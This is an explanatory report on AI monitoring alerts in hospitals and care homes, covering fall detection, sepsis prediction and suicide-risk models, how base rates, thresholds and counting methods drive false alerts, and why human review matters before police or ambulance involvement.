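# AI Monitoring Alerts in Care Settings: False Positives, Alert Fatigue and Human Review Before Outside Action

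## How AI monitoring turns a reading into an alert and a response

AI monitoring in care settings uses sensors and software to track people who may come to harm, and sends someone a message, called an alert, when one of them seems to need help. Care homes use it mainly for falls. Hospitals use it to find patients whose condition is getting worse, some mental health wards use it to check on patients at risk of self-harm, and some schools use it to search pupils' writing for signs of suicidal thinking or abuse. Families and local councils also buy it for older people who live alone. The harm a wrong alert does depends largely on who receives it and what that person does next.

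### One alert from start to finish

Hospitals in the Västra Götaland region of western Sweden are installing a fall-prevention system that will cover up to 2,400 beds. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* (Siira, Gyberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A ceiling sensor emits electromagnetic waves and continuously produces data about movement in the room. The system processes no video or sound. An algorithm compares the movement with known patterns, such as an attempt to get out of bed or a rise from a wheelchair. When a pattern meets the preset criteria, the system sends an alert to an app on the staff's phones and takes no further action. A nurse or an assistant decides whether to go to the room, when, and what to do there. Staff may also silence alerts or put the phone aside to keep the work bearable.

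Other systems work in much the same way with different parts. A sensor or a health record supplies a reading, and a model turns it into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the event is. If the score reaches a threshold that people have chosen, the system sends an alert. The person who receives it may check it by walking to the room, looking at an image or making a phone call. Staff on site then respond, and occasionally they call someone outside the care setting.

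The choice of threshold depends partly on how many staff are available to review alerts. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (2026) describes software that flags emergency patients who may be addicted to opioids. The hospital team had few people to look into each flag, so they considered the expected number of alerts per shift when setting the threshold. They accepted that the model would miss some patients and relied on simpler rules, such as the patient's stated reason for coming in, to catch some of those. Designers can also require a reading to stay abnormal for a set time before an alert goes out, which screens out brief glitches but delays the alert.

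Researchers have studied the steps before an alert more thoroughly than the steps after it. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards. It found stronger evidence that the devices detect abnormal readings than that they improve patients' outcomes. Many of the studies did not report how staff rechecked the patient or when they called for help.

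### What the systems take in

Between 66% and 75% of falls in nursing homes happen in the resident's own room, according to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, so the bedroom is the obvious place for a sensor. An ordinary camera captures the most detail. A depth camera measures the distance to objects. The one in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* was mounted on the ceiling and used near-infrared light, so it worked in the dark. It took five frames a second, and a computer on site processed them. Thermal cameras also work at night, but people remain identifiable in the images, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*.

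Radar detects movement without producing a recognisable picture. A pressure sensor under the mattress can detect whether someone is lying down or sitting up, and *Artificial intelligence applications in long-term care facilities* describes floors with pressure sensors that track a resident's walk and posture. Microphones pick up a cry or a thud. Wearable devices, often a patch on the chest or a band on the wrist, measure heart rate, breathing or the jolt of a fall. Other systems use no sensors and work from diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in a health record, or from written text, such as a pupil's messages.

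Sensors that give residents more privacy make alerts harder to check remotely. A supervisor in an office can look at a camera image to see whether the resident is on the floor, but a mattress pad or the Swedish ceiling sensor provides no such picture, so someone has to walk to the room.

Each input also has its own sources of error. Movement and posture can distort a wearable device's estimate of breathing rate. Siira and colleagues report that, in an earlier Swedish pilot of AI fall prevention, the system sometimes could not tell patients from visitors or staff. In Swiss pilots, about 30% of falls set off no alert because the patient moved in an unusual way, such as by rolling out of a low bed.

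### Detecting an event and predicting one

A detection system reports something that has already happened, such as a fall. Its alerts are fairly easy to check because someone can go to the room and see whether the resident is on the floor.

A prediction system warns of a possible future event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the coming hours or a suicide attempt in the coming months. The model in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* warns before the patient's heart stops, so a nurse who goes to the bedside may find the patient looking no different from an hour ago even if the alert is right. If the nurse acts on the alert and no arrest follows, nobody can be certain whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

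Bed-exit alarms involve both detection and prediction, because they detect a resident leaving bed in order to prevent a fall. When a resident gets up, walks to the toilet and comes back safely, the alert is correct as a report of a bed exit but false as a warning of a fall. An accuracy figure for such a system means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers measured it against bed exits or falls.

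### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a system monitors 100 resident-nights (one resident for one night each), and a fall happens on 10 of them. The figures are invented, and real falls are much rarer.

| | Fall | No fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No alert | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 12 alerts on nights without a fall are false positives, or false alerts. The 2 falls without an alert are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that don't trigger one, here 78 out of 90, or 87%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, here 8 out of 20, or 40%.

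The false-positive rate is different from the share of alerts that are false, though people often confuse them. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of AI in drug safety, explains the difference. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so in the table it is 12 out of 90, or 13%. The share of alerts that are false is 1 minus PPV, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 13%, while the staff who answer the alerts find no fall in 60% of cases. PPV drops as the event gets rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

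Lowering the alert threshold misses fewer patients but produces more false alarms. Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, trained a model on the records of a large German university hospital to predict which inpatients would fall. At a threshold of 0.50, about 81% of the alerts were right, but the model flagged only about 16% of the patients who fell. At 0.08, it flagged 67% of them, but the share of alerts that were right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) dropped to 16%. The model produced 9,139 alerts to find 1,450 patients who fell, or about six alerts for each one.

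Even those results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the model used the full window of each patient's record. A version that used only the first 24 hours in hospital, which is closer to what a nurse knows early in a stay, flagged 10% of the patients who fell at the 0.08 threshold, and 9% of its alerts were correct.

Alert burden is the number of alerts staff must handle in a given time. It can differ greatly between two systems that catch the same share of events. The cardiac arrest study compared its model with NEWS2, a standard British score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. At the NEWS2 threshold for an emergency response, NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 40% and produced 0.757 alarms per bed per day. The model had a sensitivity of 42% and produced 0.0455 alarms per bed per day. In a 20-bed unit, that is about fifteen alarms a day with NEWS2 and about one with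 the model. A heavy burden can lead to alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding.

### Review, relay and external action

A person who handles an alert may review it or only relay it. To review an alert, a person must see evidence about the event, check the alert against it, and have the power to stop or change the response. A person who passes the alert on without any evidence to check it against is relaying it. For example, a care assistant who goes to the room, finds the resident asleep and closes the alert has reviewed it. A receptionist who reads "possible fall, room 12" on a screen and phones for an ambulance has relayed it. If a company rule requires the care assistant to call an ambulance whatever she finds in the room, her check does not count as review because she cannot change the response.

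The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025) estimates that 2 million people in the UK use telecare, a service that links a device in the home, often a pendant with a button, to a call centre. Some devices also send an alert automatically when they detect a fall. The consumer organisation Which? says that staff at the centre then decide whether to call the emergency services or a contact the user has chosen.

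How well a call handler can judge an alert depends largely on whether they can talk to the user. TSA's *Digital Alarm Protocols for Grouped Living Homes*, guidance from the sector's advisory body in Britain, describes good voice contact as crucial to choosing the right response. A user who answers can explain that she dropped the pendant. If nobody answers, the handler has only a name, an address and an alert, and mostly passes the alert on rather than reviewing it.

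Most responses stay inside the setting, such as helping a resident up, taking her blood pressure or checking on her more often. External action involves someone from outside, such as the police, an ambulance crew, the family or a safeguarding authority (a public body that looks into suspected abuse or neglect). Schulte-Althoff and colleagues argue that a false alert about an inpatient fall leads to cheap, low-risk precautions, and that many hospitals therefore choose a low alert threshold and accept the extra alerts. Their argument holds only while the response stays inside the hospital, where a needless check takes a few minutes. A needless police visit is hard to undo, which is one reason to have someone review an alert before anyone outside is contacted.

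### A hospital ward and a care home at night

Hospitals usually have more people to do the checking. In *Administering Antineoplastic Parenteral Cancer Therapy in the Patient's Home*, a 2026 interview study, a hospital nurse said that in an emergency on her ward, a couple of colleagues rush in and the on-call doctor can be there in five minutes. She pointed out that this would not be the case in someone's home.

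Care homes are closer to private homes in this respect. In Swedish nursing homes, a physician normally visits once a week or as needed, according to *COVID-19 guidelines and media influenced ethical care in nursing homes*. A South Korean nurse interviewed for *Registered Nurses' Experiences of End-of-Life Care in Nursing Homes of South Korea* said, "Practically, there is no doctor here," and she made the decisions herself when a resident got worse on her shift.

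Nurses are scarce at night too. In Ohio nursing homes in 2023, the overnight shift averaged 14 residents to each nurse aide, 23 to each licensed nurse and 63 to each registered nurse, the more highly qualified grade, according to the Ohio Department of Aging and Scripps Gerontology Center's *Nursing Homes in Ohio* (2026). At those ratios, a home of 70 residents would have about five aides and three nurses, one of them registered. Homes elsewhere may have no nurse on duty. Only 26.9% of the German dementia units in *Typology of Dementia-Specific Care Units* always had a registered nurse on the night shift, and three of the five Scottish homes in *An Ethnographic Exploration of Social‐Ecological Influences on Physical Activity in Care Homes* had none on duty and relied on visiting nurses.

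When few staff are on duty, alerts, including false ones, compete for their time with care already under way. Staff who are busy with one resident often cannot leave, and *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* notes that another resident may already have fallen by the time someone reaches the alarm.

Care home staff know the residents, which gives them one advantage as reviewers. Moore, Glogowska and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*, interviewed 25 care home staff in the UK about what they do when a resident suddenly seems unwell. Staff look for changes from what is normal for that person, and most take readings such as temperature and pulse. Some then watch and wait, for a few hours to three days. Staff without clinical training tended to call for outside help sooner, and one senior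 carer said reporting a worry straight away meant "we're covered" if something went wrong.

The contrast between the two settings has exceptions. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* reports that nurses in three Kenyan hospitals commonly worked the night shift with only students to help, and one nurse spoke of a ward with 45 patients. But where a hospital has a doctor on call, staff can get a second opinion on a doubtful alert without going outside the hospital. A carer on a night shift has to ring a GP or an ambulance service for that opinion, so the check may itself be an external action.

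## Why most alerts about rare events are false

In any given hour, nearly every resident of a care home is safe, so a monitoring system that raises a false alert in only a tiny share of those safe hours can produce more false alerts than true ones. This is why the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, drops as the event gets rarer.

### How the base rate sets the PPV

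True alerts can only come from periods in which the event happens. To find how common they are, multiply the base rate (how often the event occurs) by the sensitivity. False alerts come from all the other periods. To find how common those are, multiply the share of periods without an event by the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The PPV is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

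PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s. An 18-year-old student donated blood and received a letter saying that her HIV test was repeatedly positive and that a second type of test was inconclusive. The first test caught almost every infection and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of uninfected people, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had HIV at the time. Among 10,000 such women, the test would flag the 2 who had the virus and about 50 who did not, so the chance that she was infected was around 4%.

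The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, is the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of the event. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found pooled ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. They then calculated how often alerts from a model with a ratio of 10 would be right. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, 0.1% of alerts would be right. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 17% would be right. If the model instead predicted further self-harm in those patients, which happens to 16% of them, 66% would be right.

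A PPV can also look good merely because researchers tested the model on a sample in which events were common. Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey, one of the 53, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. The patients made up 45% of the sample, and the PPV was 83.5%. Spittal and colleagues use a self-harm rate of 1.5% a year for the general population. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9%.

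### A home with 50 rooms

A hypothetical care home has 50 rooms. A system scores every room once an hour, which makes 1,200 room-hours a day, and one real event happens each day. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. On an average day, it sends 0.9 true alerts. It also sends false alerts for 0.5% of the 1,199 room-hours without an event, or about 6 a day. The PPV is therefore 0.9 divided by 6.9, or about 13%. The table shows how these results change with the specificity or the base rate.

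| Real events | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 99.5% | 0.9 a day | 6 a day | 13% |
| One a day | 99.9% | 0.9 a day | 1.2 a day | 43% |
| One a month | 99.5% | 0.9 a month | 180 a month | 0.5% |
| One a month | 99.9% | 0.9 a month | 36 a month | 2.4% |

Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV in the top row only from 13% to 14%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would more than triple it, because most alerts come from hours in which nothing happened.

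A real home of this size would average less than one fall a day. Aged care residents in *Development and internal validation of a dynamic fall risk prediction* had 7.76 falls per 1,000 resident-days, or one every 2.6 days among 50 residents. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* found 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents a year in UK homes, or about one every six days among 50 residents. With a specificity of 99.5%, the invented system would have a PPV of 5.5% at the higher rate and 2.5% at the lower one.

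Overall accuracy does not show how many alerts are false or how many events are missed. The system in the top row is right in 99.5% of room-hours, but a system that never sent an alert would be right in 99.9% of them and would miss every event. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also describes this failure.

Psychologists studied this problem long before alerts were automated. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen asked whether a test leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that readers could seldom tell because published studies almost never gave the base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities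 in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that colleagues mistook a test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman and colleagues applied the argument to car collision warnings. Crashes are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

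Reporting has since improved only partly. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* covers 22 articles on real-world fall detectors, of which 18 reported sensitivity, nine specificity and two a false-positive rate.

### Counting by hour, by person and by alert

Each resident in the invented home gets 24 scores a day. If errors are independent, a safe resident's chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.995<sup>24</sup>, or about 11%, in a day and 57% in a week. The same system therefore gives false alerts in 0.5% of safe room-hours and for about 11% of safe residents each day, and 87% of its alerts are false. In practice errors probably cluster, since one restless sleeper or badly placed sensor can cause many of them. Fewer residents would then be affected, but staff would get just as many alerts.

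Scoring more often adds false alerts unless specificity also improves. If the system scored each room every five minutes with the same specificity, it would produce 14,400 scores and about 72 false alerts a day.

A detector that checks for an event every few seconds therefore needs extremely high specificity. Harari, Shawen and colleagues (2021), in *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*, gave phones to 23 people at high risk of falling. Over 2,070 days of use, the software assessed 14.9 million five-second windows of movement. It detected 27 of 37 falls and sent 45 false alerts, or one every 46 days. Stumbles caused 19 of the false alerts. The specificity was 99.9998%, yet only 37.5% of the alerts were true. With a specificity of 99.9%, the same phones would have sent about 14,900 false alerts, or seven per person per day.

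How researchers count alerts can also change how accurate a system appears. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, part of a widely used hospital records system, scores each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital visits while the model ran in silent mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians. The model gave six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted by prediction.

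The count by patient uses one score per visit. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts are left out. For everyone else, it is the highest score of the whole visit, so ten false alerts count as one. Patients without sepsis also left much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had less time to produce false alerts about them. The count by prediction uses a score from every hour and checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse on duty experiences, but it overstates the number of alerts in hospitals where the software does not repeat an alert every hour.

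Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's predictions of who would develop sepsis became barely better than chance. They suggest that patients heading for sepsis often set off an alert too early, so the mute silenced later, better-timed alerts.

### What moving the threshold gains and loses

*Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) measured the trade-off between missed falls and false alarms for a movement sensor worn on the lower back, using recordings of 143 real falls and 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity. The last column below converts the paper's hourly rates to a 12-hour day.

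| Falls detected | False alarms per hour | False alarms per wearer in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 64.3% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 81.1% | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 93.7% | 2.78 | 33 |
| 95.1% | 5.56 | 67 |

Catching each additional fall adds more false alarms than catching the one before. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth doubles the false alarms to catch two more falls out of 143.

At the setting that detected 81% of falls, the study reported that 54% of alarms were real falls (the positive predictive value, or PPV). That figure depends on a test set with 143 falls and 180 hours of ordinary activity, which makes falls far more frequent than in a care home. If residents wore the sensor for 12 hours a day and fell at the rate of 7.76 per 1,000 resident-days, the sensor would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for each fall it detected.

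Choosing an alert threshold with a higher PPV means missing more events. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* tested NEWS, the predecessor of the NEWS2 score. NEWS caught 72% of the events at a threshold where 5% of alerts were correct, and 42% at a threshold where 10% were correct.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, calculate how staff capacity should change the alert threshold. In their example of 100 people, flagging someone raises their chance of asking for help from 10% to 60%. If staff can see 40 people, they should flag the 60 with the highest scores, because many of those flagged will not come. If staff can see only 10, they should flag 30, since more flags would let lower-risk people take places from higher-risk ones. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly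 used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. In the model, staff choose at random when more people ask for help than they can see. A nurse who can see who looks ill would lose less of the benefit, but a carer with five identical alerts on her phone would be choosing almost at random.

### Why the AUC can look excellent

Developers often summarize a model's performance with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen event higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

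That comparison involves one non-event at a time, but in the 50-room home, the hour of the real event is compared with 1,199 others. Even with an AUC of 0.99, an average of 12 safe room-hours a day would score higher than the event. The AUC also includes the whole curve, most of which covers thresholds that no home would use. Any false-positive rate above 1% would mean at least 12 false alerts a day here, and those rates make up 99% of the curve's width.

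One of Palmerini and colleagues' detectors had an AUC of 0.996 and caught 88% of falls, but it gave more than one false alarm per wearer per hour, a rate they judged unusable in any real setting. Harari and colleagues' phone software had an AUC of 0.995 in laboratory tests with simulated falls, and it gave one false alarm every 46 days in daily life. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but nobody could have predicted the difference in false alarm rates from the two AUCs.

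Statisticians disagree about whether this makes the AUC misleading. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it does for hospital early warning scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see "no grounds" for this criticism, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that the AUC means the same thing however rare the event is. Both papers are right that the AUC measures how well a model ranks people. But Van Calster and colleagues also say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, adds that the AUC does not show how much work false alarms create. To find that out, a buyer should ask the supplier for the number of alerts per day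 at its proposed threshold.

A product with a higher AUC can be the worse choice. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two hypothetical scores. One has an AUC of 0.93 and, at a usable threshold, catches 85% of deteriorating patients with 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about 11% of them true. The other has an AUC of 0.88 and catches 70% with six alerts a day, 30% of them true. Many wards would prefer the second. In Chan and colleagues' sepsis simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.806 led to treatment for up to 22.8% more true cases than a model with an AUC of 0.826, with each at its best threshold.

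### When a low PPV is acceptable

An alert with a low PPV can still be worth using. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that a PPV of 50% would be poor for a diagnosis, but for an early warning it means assessing only two patients to find one who is deteriorating. That is worthwhile if the assessment is brief and a delay could kill. Van Calster and colleagues describe doctors who recommend advanced surgery when the risk of ovarian cancer reaches 10%. Those doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat, because they judge the benefit of treating a cancer to be nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Checking on a resident does far less harm than surgery, so a much lower PPV could be acceptable.

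Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, make this argument against critics of suicide prediction. Fazel helped to develop one such model. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care, which found that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls would be worth the cost if at least 0.8% of the patients flagged went on to attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, was 1.7%. The models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had PPVs of 6% to 17%, well above both thresholds. However, the thresholds come from modelling, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

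Spittal and colleagues still consider the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, partly because many people who later harm themselves are rated low risk. They would rather give every patient treated for self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) takes the same view, citing a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. This position limits the argument that easy checks make false alerts acceptable, because if a response is easy and harmless enough, staff can offer it to everyone without a prediction. A low-PPV alert is most useful when staff can't offer the response to everyone but can offer it to everyone flagged, even though most of them won't need it.

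The number of alerts matters as much as the burden of each one. If a check takes five minutes, seven alerts in the invented home with one event a day take about 35 minutes of staff time, which most homes could probably spare. But if 50 residents wore Palmerini and colleagues' sensor at the setting that caught 81% of falls, they would set off about 336 false alarms in 12 hours. Checking them would take 28 hours, which is more than two carers could do in that time even if they did nothing else. Staff would miss real falls while they checked false alarms, even if the checks themselves were harmless.

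At a PPV of 6%, phoning each person flagged may well be worthwhile. If police visited them instead, officers would see about 16 people who were not going to harm themselves for each one who was.

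## Accuracy studies of hospital alerts

A buyer needs to know a product's sensitivity and specificity in real patients to work out how many of its alerts will be true. Researchers measure these by comparing the model's scores with what later happened to the patients, a process called validation. This is easiest in hospitals because they keep timed records of tests, drugs and vital signs. The main example in this section is a pair of sepsis prediction models from Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital records software.

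### How researchers validate a model

Researchers apply a fixed definition of sepsis to the medical records from a set of hospital stays to identify which stays involved sepsis and when it began. They then choose an alert threshold and count how many sepsis cases the model flagged and how many patients without sepsis it flagged.

Researchers can measure an alert's accuracy while the model runs in silent mode, with its alerts hidden from staff, or while staff receive them. Silent mode gives cleaner results, because live alerts can change the records that researchers later use to judge them. Some definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. A false alert that prompts a doctor to order both may therefore be counted as correct. Early treatment can also prevent sepsis, in which case the useful alert that led to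 it may be counted as false.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation. They studied 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

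At the threshold Michigan used, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of those in the study. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that doctors still gave 60% of the missed patients antibiotics in time.

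Epic replied that Michigan had not tuned the model before testing it and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model already missed two thirds of cases at the low threshold. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. The researchers pointed out that these patients made up only 7% of sepsis cases. An Epic spokesperson cited the same patients in the model's defense, telling TechTarget that it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient, and the study could not show whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment.

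Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic later said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition". It switched to the international consensus definition for its second model.

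### Alerts that arrive after the doctor

A sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from such alerts. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

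| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing. The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* that the model probably relied on health data that reflected clinicians' suspicions. Part of the drop may also be because the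 model had less data early in a stay.

The model did little better as an early warning in two Houston emergency departments, where staff received its alerts throughout 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, which may have added to the delay.

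### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. All four had tuned the model and were using it for live alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

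| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, counted by visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
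| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depended less on doctors having already suspected sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

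Most of the model's alerts were still false, and its performance varied widely between hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients or get far more alerts than it expected. The model did worst at the two large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, where patients had more complex illnesses and more of them developed sepsis after admission.

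The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

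The live alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, so the effect was probably small. The hospitals had also been using version 1 for alerts before the switch.

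### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one tuned copy of version 2 against three definitions of sepsis. They ran it in silent mode at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, and collected its scores for 198,494 visits. The PPVs below use thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity.

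| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

More than twice as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1. An alert about a patient who met only Sepsis-3 therefore counted as a true positive under that definition and a false positive under SEP-1. The model's AUC was highest under SEP-1, but its PPV was well below its PPV under Sepsis-3 because SEP-1 cases were rarer.

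The definitions also put the onset of sepsis at different times, which changes how much warning the model appears to give. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the Adult Sepsis Event definition and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. When a definition sets a later onset, the model has more time to send an alert before it, even if the patient's illness follows the same course.

Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, so a hospital that wants to improve its SEP-1 quality scores should not rely on the Sepsis-3 results. Under Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold flagged 21% of all visits. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

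### How the unit of counting changes the result

Researchers also have to decide how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. In the Houston study, version 1 sent alerts in 7,183 visits. The PPV was 7.6% when Ostermayer and colleagues required sepsis within six hours, and 31.4% when they counted sepsis at any point in the stay. In the higher figure, alerts sent after sepsis had begun also count as correct.

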